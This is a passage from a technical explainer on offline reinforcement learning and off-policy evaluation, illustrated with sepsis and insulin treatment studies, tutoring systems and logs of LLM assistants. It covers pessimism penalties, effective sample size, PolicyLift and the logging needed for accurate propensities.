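The 16,265 sepsis patients came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from Boston. Zhang and colleagues used the first three treatment decisions for each patient and described the patient's state by 43 measurements. The reward was the negative of the SOFA score, which rises as organs fail. They trained each method on a random half of the patients, evaluated it on the other half, and averaged the results over 200 such splits.

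POLAR with a penalty of c = 20 had the highest estimated value. Penalties of 5 and 10 also did better than no penalty, but 50 was too large. POLAR also scored higher than DDQN, DTR-Q, MOPO and MILO. DTRreg was not compared because the software cannot handle two drugs at once.

All of these values are importance-sampling estimates, and no doctor treated a patient according to the policy. If doctors' choices had matched a policy's recommended dose combination one time in five at each of the three stages, only 0.8% of patients, or about 65 in a test half of 8,100, would have received the recommended treatment every time. POLAR's policies spread their probability over several doses, so their estimates can use more of the records, but the estimates still depend most on the patients whose treatment happened to agree with the policy. Using 200 splits averages out the luck of the split but doesn't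 help much with this problem, because the splits reuse the same patients.

The methods' recommended doses can be compared with the doctors' without using importance weights. Doctors began with low vasopressor doses and raised them at later stages, and POLAR's policy did the same. DTR-Q recommended first-stage doses that Zhang and colleagues consider dangerously high, while DDQN and MOPO recommended nearly the same mix of doses at every stage. The resemblance to the doctors' doses makes POLAR's policy look plausible, but it doesn't show that the policy is better than theirs. MILO's doses also closely resembled the doctors', but its estimated value was lower than POLAR's.

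### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The best value of the penalty multiplier c was 50 in one simulated setting and 20 on the sepsis records, and neither value carries over to a new problem. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing c by cross-validation. With real records, this means comparing off-policy estimates, which are least reliable for the poorly covered policies that a small penalty allows.

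The spreadsheet log from the first section shows the danger. Suppose the developer trains on half of the log, and the resulting policy chooses strategy C (coaching) with no penalty and A (answering at once) with a moderate penalty. The other half contains about two ratings of C. If only 40% of users would like coaching, both ratings will still be thumbs-up 16% of the time. When that happens, the unpenalised policy gets an estimated value of 1.0, against about 0.62 for A, so the developer sets the penalty to zero and ends up relying on the kind of lucky average that pessimism was supposed to guard against.

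Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, avoid this step by fixing a probability in advance, usually 0.9 or 0.95. Their method is Bayesian: it starts from a prior distribution over the weights of a model that predicts the reward, and updates it with the log to get a posterior distribution. For a single decision, it then works as follows:

1. Approximate the posterior by a normal distribution and mark out a region around its centre that holds 95% of the probability.
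2. Draw many sets of weights from the posterior and discard those outside the region.
3. For each history and action, record the lowest reward that any remaining set of weights predicts.
4. Choose the action for which this lowest prediction is highest.

When there are several stages, the method works backwards from the last, as pessimistic value iteration does. If the model is correct, then as the log and the number of draws grow, the cautious predictions are lower bounds for all histories and actions at once, with the chosen probability. The guaranteed limit on the shortfall then depends only on the uncertainty along the best policy's path, as with POLAR.

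Even with a fixed probability, the result depends on the developer's choices. On the spreadsheet log, with a flat prior and the three approval rates as the weights, the 95% region gives lower limits of about 0.60 for A and 0.59 for B (asking first), so the method keeps A. At 80% it would choose B. But the developer can say what 95% means and settle on it before seeing any estimates, which isn't possible with a multiplier of 20.

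In practice, the method is far less cautious than the theorem requires, because it uses a limited number of draws. A neural network of the size that Zhou and colleagues used, with 47 patient measurements as inputs, has about 1,000 weights. If predictions are roughly linear in the weights, the edge of the 95% region is more than 30 standard deviations below the average prediction, whereas the lowest of 10,000 draws is typically about 4 below. The smaller penalty is probably fortunate, since a penalty of 30 standard deviations would rule out almost everything except the most common treatment. Even a million draws would reach only about 5 standard deviations below the average, which helps to explain why Zhou and colleagues found the results fairly insensitive to the number of draws.

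The toy comparison has two treatments and a patient described by two numbers, S₁ and S₂. The expected reward is S₁ + 2S₂ under the first treatment and 1.2 times that under the second, so the second is better when the sum is positive and worse when it is negative. The comparison tested the Bayesian method against pessimistic value iteration at multipliers from 0 to 10, using logs where the worse treatment was rare and logs with good coverage. Pessimistic value iteration's losses varied widely with the multiplier, while the Bayesian method's losses were much more stable.

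Larger simulations, with 500 to 3,000 patients, gave similar results. Both pessimistic methods beat ordinary learning when coverage was poor. When coverage was good and there was only one decision, pessimistic value iteration penalised too heavily, while the Bayesian method did about as well as ordinary learning. The Bayesian method also won every two-stage comparison, but there it used a neural network and was compared with a linear model, so the penalty may not explain its advantage.

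On the MIMIC-III records, the Bayesian method had a higher estimated reward than both the same network without pessimism and conservative Q-learning, another cautious method, at its default settings. Zhou and colleagues did not run pessimistic value iteration on these data because they expected a linear model to fit badly. The hospital results therefore do not show whether a fixed probability works better than a well-tuned multiplier. The learned policy mostly recommended no vasopressor and either no fluid or the highest dose. Doctors also tended to withhold vasopressors, but they varied the fluid dose. The reward estimates again came from importance sampling, so although the method does not need such estimates for tuning, the final evaluation still relies on them.

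### The dispute over sepsis policies

How far to trust results from hospital records has been in dispute since 2018. That year, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a sepsis treatment policy, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Every four hours, it assigns a patient to one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 dose combinations, with survival as the reward. Its developers excluded treatments that doctors rarely gave instead of subtracting a graded penalty.

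Three of these researchers had already helped document how such policies go wrong. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a standard algorithm on sepsis records and found that it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained no similar patients who had gone untreated, so the algorithm favored the option with no recorded deaths. An uncertainty penalty directly remedies this error, because Γ is large for a treatment option that such patients never received.

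The other problems they found lie in the evaluation, where a penalty during training does not help:

- The fitted model put the learned policy's value at about 70, on a scale where a policy under which every patient survived would score about 50.
- One importance-sampling method ranked "never treat anyone" above all the other policies, because it kept only the patients who had received no treatment, and these were the healthier ones.
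- Only 25 of 3,855 test patients had received what the learned policy recommended throughout.
- Plots of mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses had a reassuring U shape, with the fewest deaths where the two agreed. A random policy and a policy of no treatment produced the same shape, because sicker patients receive higher doses.

The learned policy also depended heavily on how patients were summarised. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices. They advise researchers to consider only treatments that doctors gave and policies close to the doctors' own. Pessimistic learning favours roughly the same treatments and policies.

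Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the AI Clinician more sharply in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that in the original paper's results, giving no drugs usually scored higher than what the doctors had done. They then built their own version from 5,366 patients, and in one case it recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was dangerously low. They argued that importance sampling allows this because hard cases where the policy departs from the doctors' choices get almost no weight in its score. Deaths in those cases therefore lower the doctors' score but barely affect the policy's. They also objected to summarizing data in four-hour blocks, because if a patient's pressure collapses and recovers after a vasopressor within one block, the summary can look as if a doctor gave the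 drug to someone with normal pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the re-creation was a different model, trained on a narrower group of patients, and that one hand-picked case proves nothing. This is fair, so Jeter and colleagues did not show that the AI Clinician itself withholds treatment. The reply also argued that the high score for giving no drugs comes from an estimate that uses only the healthiest patients. The AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, they argued, so the same bias cannot explain its score.

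That answer is weaker because Komorowski and colleagues concede that the estimator can rank an absurd policy above real doctors, and a policy can benefit from a milder version of the same selection without recommending "no drugs" everywhere. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the logged decisions matched the recommended treatment. But if each of three successive recommendations has a 5% chance of matching what the doctor did, only one patient in 8,000 will match all three, and the average stay in their data was about 14 decisions. They agreed with their critics on the main practical point, that the system was nowhere near ready to direct treatment and needed prospective tests, in which researchers follow new patients.

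### Learned policies and real patients

The AI Clinician's developers began by checking its safety. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment. According to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, the team compared how often doctors and the policy broke safety rules written by experts, then retrained the policy with a negative reward for each breach, which made it safer in the scenarios they considered. Because these penalties depend on medical knowledge rather than on the amount of data, they can discourage a treatment that is common in the records but harmful.

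The next step was to run the system in British hospitals. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a study in two NHS trusts that started in "shadow mode", in which the system produced recommendations that the doctors on duty did not see. In a later stage, doctors would see the recommendations and judge whether they were acceptable. The registry entry for the follow-up, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), lists 64 planned participants, including the doctors judging the system. It gives the study's status as unknown, with no update since February 2023.

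Neither study was designed to show whether patients do better. Researchers have also used patient cases to test how AI advice affects doctors' sepsis decisions, most recently in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). Reviews from the same year still call for prospective evaluation before anyone uses such policies at the bedside. One, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, adds that the assumption of no unrecorded confounding is rarely true, because a doctor's overall impression of a patient influences treatment but does not appear in the record.

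Research on insulin dosing has gone further. The problem is easier than sepsis treatment because blood glucose shows within hours whether a dose was right, while a sepsis policy that aims at survival gets one result after a long series of decisions. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. Like POLAR, the policy learns by interacting with a fitted model of the patient. As a precaution, they also trained it to imitate clinicians' doses, which kept its doses within a reasonable range.

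Some of their early evidence was that patients did best when their actual dose was close to the recommended one, the kind of evidence Gottesman and colleagues had warned about. They also ran a comparison on 40 patients, in which the policy's doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. They then used the system to treat 16 patients, whose mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L without any severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). The trial had no control group, and patients with poorly controlled diabetes would probably have improved under a hospital doctor's care too, so it mainly shows that the policy was usable and did no obvious harm in a small group.

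*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomised trial. Several of the trial's investigators had worked on the earlier policy, but it is unclear whether the system they tested also used reinforcement learning. According to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, patients whose doses followed the system's advice spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range over five days, compared with 73.6% for patients of senior endocrinologists. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, which met the trial's standard for being no worse than the specialists but did not show that the system was better.

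## Choosing what counts as an action and measuring coverage

The sepsis researchers sorted every treatment decision into one of 25 dose combinations and could then count how often doctors had chosen each one. An assistant's log contains only text, so the developer must first decide what counts as an action. An action could be a *token* (the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step), a whole reply, or the strategy behind a reply, such as asking a question before answering. This choice determines the size of the importance weights, and therefore how many logged conversations are useful for judging a new policy.

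### Tokens and whole replies

Tokens are a natural choice of action because a language model computes a probability for every token it writes. A reply of 200 tokens is then a sequence of 200 actions, and its importance weight is the product of 200 ratios. Suppose the new model gives each token of a logged reply a probability 1.1 times as high as the old model did. This difference is small for a single token, but the weight of the whole reply is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. If each ratio were 0.9, the weight would be less than one billionth. A few replies would therefore dominate the estimate again.

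Treating the whole reply as one action doesn't change the weight, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. But it reduces a conversation with ten turns of 200 tokens each from 2,000 decisions to 10. The developer loses no information about users, because users react only to the complete reply.

In real training runs, models have moved even further than in this example. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites runs from 2022 in which the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and its starting point exceeded 25. This divergence is the average log of the ratio between a reply's probability under the trained model and its probability under the original, taken over replies the trained model writes. A typical reply was therefore about e²⁵, or 72 billion, times as probable under the trained model.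 Spread over 200 tokens, that is a ratio of 1.13 per token. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites the same runs and also reports a divergence of 456 between one version of Google's Gemma model and a smaller version trained on data it produced. The paper concludes that a developer is unlikely to learn the best policy from a fixed log.

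That conclusion is stronger than their theorem requires. In the theorem, coverage depends on how much two models of users' preferences can differ on the best policy's replies when they nearly match on the logged ones. The largest probability ratio is only an upper limit on this difference. If preferences depend on a few features, such as length and tone, and the logged replies vary in those features, the difference can stay small even if the old model would almost never have written the new replies. Xiong and colleagues use the same idea when they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. But the developer has to pick the right features, because leaving one out causes an error that more data of the same kind will not correct.

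### Strategies as actions

A developer who treats strategies as actions makes a similar assumption, that a reply matters mostly for its strategy. *Planning without Search* (2025) separates a dialogue agent's high-level plan from the utterance that carries it out. In the spreadsheet log, a policy that always asks first gives each logged question a weight of 13.5, whether the question has 10 tokens or 200.

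A short list of actions also makes training easier. A common approach is to adjust a policy step by step to raise its importance-weighted value. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (Aouali and Sakhi, 2026) shows that this search can stall for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions, and that the number of poor solutions where it can get stuck may grow exponentially. But a shorter list may leave out the best action. A method that computes its weights for groups of actions can find the best group, but it has no basis for choosing an action within that group.

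### Long conversations

Treating strategies as actions solves the problem of long replies but not that of long conversations. Suppose a log holds 10,000 conversations of ten turns each, and the old assistant chose between two strategies with equal probability at every turn. A new policy always picks the same strategy for a given history. Each logged conversation has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the new policy at all ten turns, so about 10 conversations would match. If the old assistant had made the new policy's choice 90% of the time, about 3,500 would match.

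*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error of importance sampling can double with every step, and that dividing by the sum of the weights does not prevent this. The "options" in the title are actions that last for several steps. In a conversation, an option might be "diagnose the problem for five turns, then propose a fix". Treating this plan as one action helps only if the old assistant also followed such plans. If it instead chose independently at each turn between two equally likely actions, it would have followed a given five-turn plan in only 1 conversation in 32.

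A smaller change to the assistant is easier to evaluate. If a new policy differs from the old one only at the first turn, a logged conversation has to match the new policy's choice only at that turn. About 5,000 of the 10,000 conversations do.

### Effective sample size

Counting matches works for a policy that makes one definite choice for each history. For a policy that mixes strategies, the usual measure is the *effective sample size*,

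n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the importance weight of conversation i. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends it for finding problems when a system learns from its own log. If all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of records. If one record has nearly all the weight, it is about 1. The formula does not use the ratings, so a developer can calculate it before seeing which policy looks best.

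For the spreadsheet log, the effective sample size is 400 for "always B" (ask first) and 4 for "always C" (coaching). For an even mixture of A and B, it is about 1,480, although the log contains 5,400 uses of the two strategies, because the 400 uses of B must account for half of the total weight.

When the effective sample size is too low, researchers often *soften* the new policy. According to *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which deals with healthcare data, they let the policy take its recommended action with a probability somewhat below 1 and spread the rest over the other actions. For the log of ten-turn conversations with two equally common strategies, the effect is large:

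| Chance of using the recommended strategy at each turn | Effective sample size (of 10,000) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 |
| 90% | 71 |
| 75% | 1,070 |
| 50% (the old assistant) | 10,000 |

The estimate then applies to the softened policy. If a developer finds that the 75% version does well but releases the 100% version, only 10 conversations in the log cover the released policy.

Published medical examples are often as bad as the top row. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.9 for its policy on 500 test patients, with a single patient accounting for two thirds of the total weight. Lee et al. had already limited extreme ratios at individual steps, which affected 47% of the ratios. As they point out, their value estimates come from a fitted model, so 1.9 is not the sample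 size for those estimates. But the model must then predict the outcomes of treatment courses that hardly any test patient received.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 from 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, with a largest weight of 9.8 × 10¹⁴. It cites a rule of thumb that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the records. The percentage is a good indication of how far the new policy departs from the old one, but precision depends on the count. Ten per cent of Lee et al.'s 500 patients is only 50. With the interval used earlier for thumbs-up ratings, an effective sample size of 50 gives a half-width of 0.19 and one of 94 gives 0.14, both too wide to detect an improvement of a few percentage points.

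### Learning the strategies from the log

In the spreadsheet example, someone had to think of strategies A, B and C. Schweisthal and colleagues propose PolicyLift, a method that learns the strategies from logged contexts, replies and outcomes.

The method first trains an encoder, a small neural network that assigns each reply one of a few codes (eight in the experiments). The codes should help predict the outcome, and each should occur in all kinds of contexts. These aims can conflict. A code for "contains a formula" might predict ratings well but occur almost only in spreadsheet conversations, so the log would contain little evidence of how other users react to formulas. The training objective therefore penalizes any difference between the contexts in which a code occurs and contexts in general. Giving every reply the same code would remove all such differences, so a second penalty, for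 uneven use of the codes, prevents this.

PolicyLift then estimates each code's expected outcome in each context and picks the code with the highest estimate among those with an estimated propensity of at least 0.03 in that context. On the spreadsheet log, with A, B and C as the codes, this rule excludes C, whose propensity is 0.0007, and picks B. The threshold is a cruder safeguard than an uncertainty penalty because it treats a code just above 0.03 the same as the most common code. In a log of 5,404 records, a code with a propensity of 0.03 has about 160 uses, and the interval around its average rating has a half-width of about 0.11. A developer could also subtract an uncertainty penalty at this stage, which would change the choice back to A with the intervals from the first section.

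Finally, PolicyLift repeatedly samples replies from the old assistant in the same context and shows the user only the first that carries the chosen code. For a code with propensity p, this takes 1/p draws on average, which is 13.5 for B and at most 33 for any permitted code.

### Why the value carries over

The expected outcome of "ask first" in some context is an average over the questions that the old assistant writes there, with each question counted as often as the assistant writes it. Let μ(a) be the old assistant's probability of writing reply a, and p the propensity of the code. The first reply with the right code is a with probability

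μ(a) + (1 − p) μ(a) + (1 − p)² μ(a) + … = μ(a) / p

and this is also the share of a among the old assistant's replies with that code. The user therefore receives exactly the mixture of replies whose average outcome the log measures, so the policy's value over codes and its value over actual replies are the same. The calculation also limits the importance weights. No reply becomes more than 1/0.03, or 33, times as likely as before, whatever its length.

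If a different model wrote the questions, the equality would fail. Its questions might be longer or more pedantic than the old assistant's, and the log has no ratings of them. Schweisthal and colleagues tested this in a simulation designed to penalize replies that do not suit their context. Sampling from the old system improved the value by 0.62, while three other ways of producing an action for the same codes made it worse by 2.0 to 2.2. The theory predicts a loss, but its size here depends on how they set up the simulation.

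The equality holds for the true value of a policy over codes, but the developer has only an estimate. If confounding or too little data makes that estimate wrong, the method will produce a worse policy. The theory also covers only a single decision. Weights still multiply across turns, so a policy that always picks a code with a propensity of 1/8 reaches a weight of about a billion after ten turns.

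In practice, if the chosen code hasn't appeared after a fixed number of draws, PolicyLift sends an ordinary reply from the old assistant. The cap was 20 draws in one of the main tests. A code with a propensity of 0.03 fails to appear in 20 draws 54% of the time, so users would get less than half of the expected improvement. For strategy B, the failure rate is 21%, and the improvement over the old assistant's average rating would shrink from 0.037 to 0.029.

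### How PolicyLift performed

The most realistic test used OfflinePrompts, a benchmark from *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The old system chooses one of 100 prompts, and a language model uses it to write a sentence about a film for a particular user. A model trained on real film ratings supplies the reward. With 10,000 logged sentences, PolicyLift raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236 without seeing which prompt had produced each sentence. A method that uses the prompts scored 0.227, and another scored 0.268 with much more variation between runs.

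The second text benchmark consists of headlines that a language model wrote for real articles. The improvement was 0.048 with the balancing terms, which penalize uneven contexts and uneven use of codes, and 0.006 without them. This difference is weaker evidence for balancing than it appears, because assigning codes at random gave 0.040. According to Schweisthal and colleagues' analysis, codes that carry no information about the outcome should bring no improvement, so much of the gain probably comes from how the benchmark was built. The researchers had also added noisy signals of the true strategy to the data, which no real log would contain. On OfflinePrompts, the learned codes clearly mattered, since they gained 0.150 without balancing and 0.133 with it, while random codes gained only 0.012. Balancing did not clearly help there, although the results varied much less with it.

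In a simulation with known strategies, the gain available to a new policy depended on how much the old system varied its strategy. When the old system used its favourite strategy 48% of the time, the best possible policy over strategies gained 0.62. At 91%, each alternative fell below the threshold of 0.03, and the best permitted policy gained 0.04. An assistant that answers immediately in 92.5% of cases, like the one in the spreadsheet example, is close to the second situation.

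PolicyLift has to keep the old system running to supply replies, and it cannot choose better replies within a code. If half of the old assistant's clarifying questions are useless, half of the new one's will be too, and any harmful ones will carry over in the same proportion. All of its tests used simulated rewards, so we don't know how real users would respond to the resulting assistant.

### Strategies fixed in advance

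Many developers already have a list of actions. In Kiyohara and colleagues' method, the actions are prompts, so the language model stays unchanged and can even belong to another company. Treating each prompt separately wastes data, because different prompts can produce nearly the same sentence. If "describe the plot" and "summarise the story" do so, users' reactions to the first help predict their reactions to the second, even if the old system never used the second prompt. The method therefore computes importance weights for groups of similar sentences. Broader groups keep the weights small but introduce bias if users react differently to sentences in the same group.

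In tutoring, a single number can serve as the action. *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data* (Girard, Minn and colleagues, 2026) uses the difficulty of the next exercise. It puts students and exercises on a common scale, so that the chance of a correct answer depends on the student's proficiency minus the exercise's difficulty. A correct answer earns a reward equal to the exercise's difficulty minus that of the easiest level, and a wrong answer earns nothing. A policy is a curve, with only five adjustable numbers, that gives a distribution of difficulties for each level of proficiency. Data from thousands of different exercises can inform the policy because exercises of similar difficulty count as similar actions.

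On held-out students, the learned policies improved the estimated reward by 23.8%, 22.5% and 38.9% on three of the four logs. On the fourth, ASSISTments 2009, the best gain was about 7%. That system had given students of all abilities a narrow range of difficulties, so the log contained little evidence about other choices. A model's predictions can also be misleading when coverage is poor. On the same log, the policy with the highest value under the model of student answers had a predicted value of 0.787, but its importance-weighted estimate was 0.537, below the logged system's 0.641.

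No student has used these policies, and the reward measures success on the next exercise rather than learning over a term. The proficiency estimates also used each student's complete record, including answers given after the decision, which a live system would not have. Girard and colleagues warn that effective sample size drops when a new policy differs greatly from the old one, and they recommend deliberately varying tutoring systems' choices while logging.

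*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) takes the tutor's whole utterance as the action, which gives the tutor far more freedom than choosing a difficulty. For each turn, the researchers collected several candidate utterances from human tutors and language models. A student model predicted whether the student would answer correctly next, and another model graded the teaching. The researchers then trained a small tutor model to prefer the candidates that scored higher. But the student in the log responded to only one utterance at each turn, so the scores of the others depend on the student model.

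### A coverage check

A developer can check coverage before training anything, or whenever a candidate policy is ready:

1. **Label the strategies.** Assign a strategy to every logged reply, and have people check a sample of the rare ones. If 1% of replies are truly coaching and the labelling program also mislabels 2% of the others as coaching, the strategy appears to make up 3% of the log, but two thirds of those records are something else.
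2. **Count by type of history.** A strategy with an overall share of 7% may have 20% among long requests and none among short ones. Where its share falls below a chosen threshold, such as 3%, the new policy should not use it.
3. **Compute the weights for complete conversations.** Multiply the ratios over all turns, then calculate the effective sample size and the largest share of the total weight that any one conversation or user holds.
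4. **Compare the result with the precision required.** By the interval used earlier, a half-width of h needs an effective sample size of about 1.84/h². For 0.04, that is 1,150. If the policy falls short, the developer can soften it or limit its changes to fewer turns.
5. **Check that the weights average about 1.** They should do so if the log covers everything the new policy would do.

The last step detects a problem that effective sample size does not reveal. Suppose a new policy answers 90% of spreadsheet requests with a video, which the old assistant never did, and otherwise behaves like the old assistant. Every logged reply has a weight of 0.1. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the full 5,404, even though the log contains no reactions to 90% of the new policy's replies.

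## Knowing how the logged replies were chosen

The coverage check divides by the old assistant's propensities, so its accuracy depends on theirs. Suppose the old assistant opened with a clarifying question 10% of the time, but the log records the propensity as 0.05. For a policy that always asks, each logged question should get a weight of 1 / 0.10 = 10, but instead gets 1 / 0.05 = 20. If 1,000 conversations contain 100 such questions with an average rating of 0.6, the estimated value is 100 × 20 × 0.6 / 1,000 = 1.2, even though the highest possible rating is 1.

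This uniform error is easy to catch because the weights average 2 instead of 1, and dividing by their sum removes it. An error that affects only some conversations does more harm. Suppose half of the users send short requests and rate questions at 0.8, while the other half send long requests and rate questions at 0.4. If the same propensity error affects only short requests, dividing by the sum of the weights gives 0.67 instead of the correct 0.60.

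### What the record must contain

A propensity depends on everything that went into producing the reply, and much of this never appears in the conversation the user sees.

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer recomputes the probability with a newer version. If that version asks questions half as often, the weight doubles. |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | If the prompt told the assistant to ask first, a question looks rarer than it was, and its weight is too large. |
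| Sampling settings | At a temperature of 0.5, an option with a raw probability of 0.2 against 0.8 comes up only 6% of the time. Using 0.2 makes its weight 3.4 times too small. |
| Routing | If a second model answered, and was three times as likely to ask, the first model's probability makes the weight three times too large. |
| Retrieved documents | A reply that quotes a document looks almost impossible under both the old and the new policy, and the ratio of two tiny numbers is close to arbitrary. |
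| Tool results | The same happens here. "Take an umbrella" is a likely reply only if the weather tool returned rain. |
| Filters | If a filter rejects 20% of drafts and the model tries again, the surviving replies are 1.25 times as likely as the model's own probability implies, so their weights are 25% too large. |
| Tokens and their probabilities | The developer has to recompute the probabilities, perhaps on other software and from text that now splits into different tokens. |

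Temperature controls how strongly the sampling favours likely tokens. Another common setting, top-p, drops the least likely tokens and rescales the rest. If the remaining tokens held 90% of the probability, one with a raw probability of 0.45 was sampled with a probability of 0.50. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) therefore recommends that the serving software report the distribution it sampled from. It also recommends passing on token numbers instead of text. The dropped tokens had a propensity of 0, so no weighting can recover what users would have thought of them.

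Li and colleagues also warn against selecting logged replies by their outcome. If a developer deletes conversations that ended badly, value estimates from the remaining ones will be too high for every policy, even if the propensities are correct.

Leaving out an input doesn't always cause bias. Suppose the assistant runs with two system prompts, under which it asks first with probability 0.15 and 0.05. If a coin toss decided which prompt each conversation got, the average of 0.10 is a correct propensity for a developer who doesn't know the prompt. But it is wrong if business customers always got the first prompt and an equal number of private users got the second. Business customers then received three quarters of the logged questions. If they rate questions at 0.8 and private users at 0.5, the estimated value of "always ask" is 0.725 instead of 0.65. The weights still average 1, so the check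 from the previous section does not detect the problem.

Standard logging tools do not guarantee a complete record. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has fields for system prompts and retrieved documents. But its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* make the system prompt and the model's replies opt-in, and its *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* recommend recording temperature and top-p but do not require it. According to its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the provider named in a record may not be the one whose model replied, because some services pass requests on.

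Even a full record of the intended settings can be wrong about how replies were actually chosen. In August and September 2025, three bugs changed how Anthropic's Claude models replied. According to InfoQ (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, a server misconfiguration corrupted token generation, and a compiler bug disturbed the selection of likely tokens in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that it had identified the causes and deployed mitigations by 12 September. Suppose a similar fault sends 16% of requests to a system that asks questions with probability 0.30 instead of 0.10. The overall propensity is then 0.132, and a developer who uses 0.10 overstates the weights by 32% on average.

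### The same model on different software

Developers usually serve a model with one program and train it with another. The two programs give the same text slightly different probabilities even when the model's weights are identical. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces this to differences in how the programs carry out the same calculation. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result, and the order can change with the number of requests the server processes together. A developer who recomputes a propensity later may therefore get a different number even with the original software.

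The average difference per token was small, but for extreme tokens the logarithms of the two probabilities differed by almost 1, a factor of about 2.7. Small differences also add up. If the recomputed log-probability is too low by 0.01 at each of 200 tokens, the weight of the whole reply is too large by a factor of 7.4. If errors of that size have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the weight is typically off by about 15%.

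The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. As Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain, a tiny rounding difference can send a token through a different sub-network, and the effect spreads through all later layers. They write the ratio of the training program's probability to the serving program's as

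p + (1 − p) D

where p is the training program's probability of the token and D is the ratio of the odds under the two programs. If D is 3, a token with p = 0.99 has a ratio of only 1.02, while one with p = 0.2 has a ratio of 2.6. The mismatch therefore matters most where the model was unsure what to write, and these are often the points where one reply starts to differ from another.

Multiplying by this ratio corrects the mismatch exactly, but a few tokens with extreme ratios then dominate the estimate. In one model that Yu and colleagues measured, the theoretical bound on the error was more than twenty times as large with the exact correction as with none. They cap the ratio instead, which introduces some bias but makes the estimates more stable. Their method still requires the probability that the serving program recorded when it chose the token.

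*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* measures how much the mismatch affects training when nothing else differs. It compares training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a standard serving program and with one that reproduces the training program's probabilities exactly. With the standard program, the reward on held-out problems rose to 0.293 and then fell to 0.067. With matching probabilities, it reached 0.534.

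Recording the probabilities correctly was not enough to prevent this. In a longer experiment with a smaller model, the training reward stayed around 0.93 with matching software, but fell to about 0.4 with recorded probabilities and to nearly zero with recomputed ones. The researchers think the reward fell even with recorded probabilities because the new policy's probabilities still came from the training program, so some of its improvements did not carry over to the program that wrote the replies. A developer computing importance weights from a log should therefore take the propensity from the software that wrote the old replies, and the new policy's probability from the software that will write the new ones.

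These experiments drew fresh replies throughout training. Li and colleagues also tested a case closer to a log, in which the original model kept supplying the replies while the trained model moved away from it. A small model solved 8.2% of arithmetic puzzles before training. It solved 0.2% after training without any correction, 20.9% with importance weights and 32.0% with the best correction, compared with 46.5% when the replies came from the current model. In a larger model, importance weighting began to fail after 11 training steps, when the effective sample size fell below half of the sample. Li and colleagues respond by drawing new replies from the updated model, but a developer with a fixed log would have no user reactions to those replies.

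Mismatches between token probabilities matter less if the actions are strategies. A developer who still has the old assistant can give it a logged history, draw 1,000 replies, and count how many begin with a question. If the propensity is 0.074, the count will be 74, give or take 8, an error of about 11%. But this only works if the log contains all the inputs in the table above.

### Propensities reconstructed afterwards

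If the old system is no longer available, the developer can train a model to predict which action that system would have taken. Ozolcer and Bae (2025) did this in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* for an assistant that discusses data from people's wearable devices. Seven students used the assistant over several days and rated 280 of its 350 replies from one to five stars.

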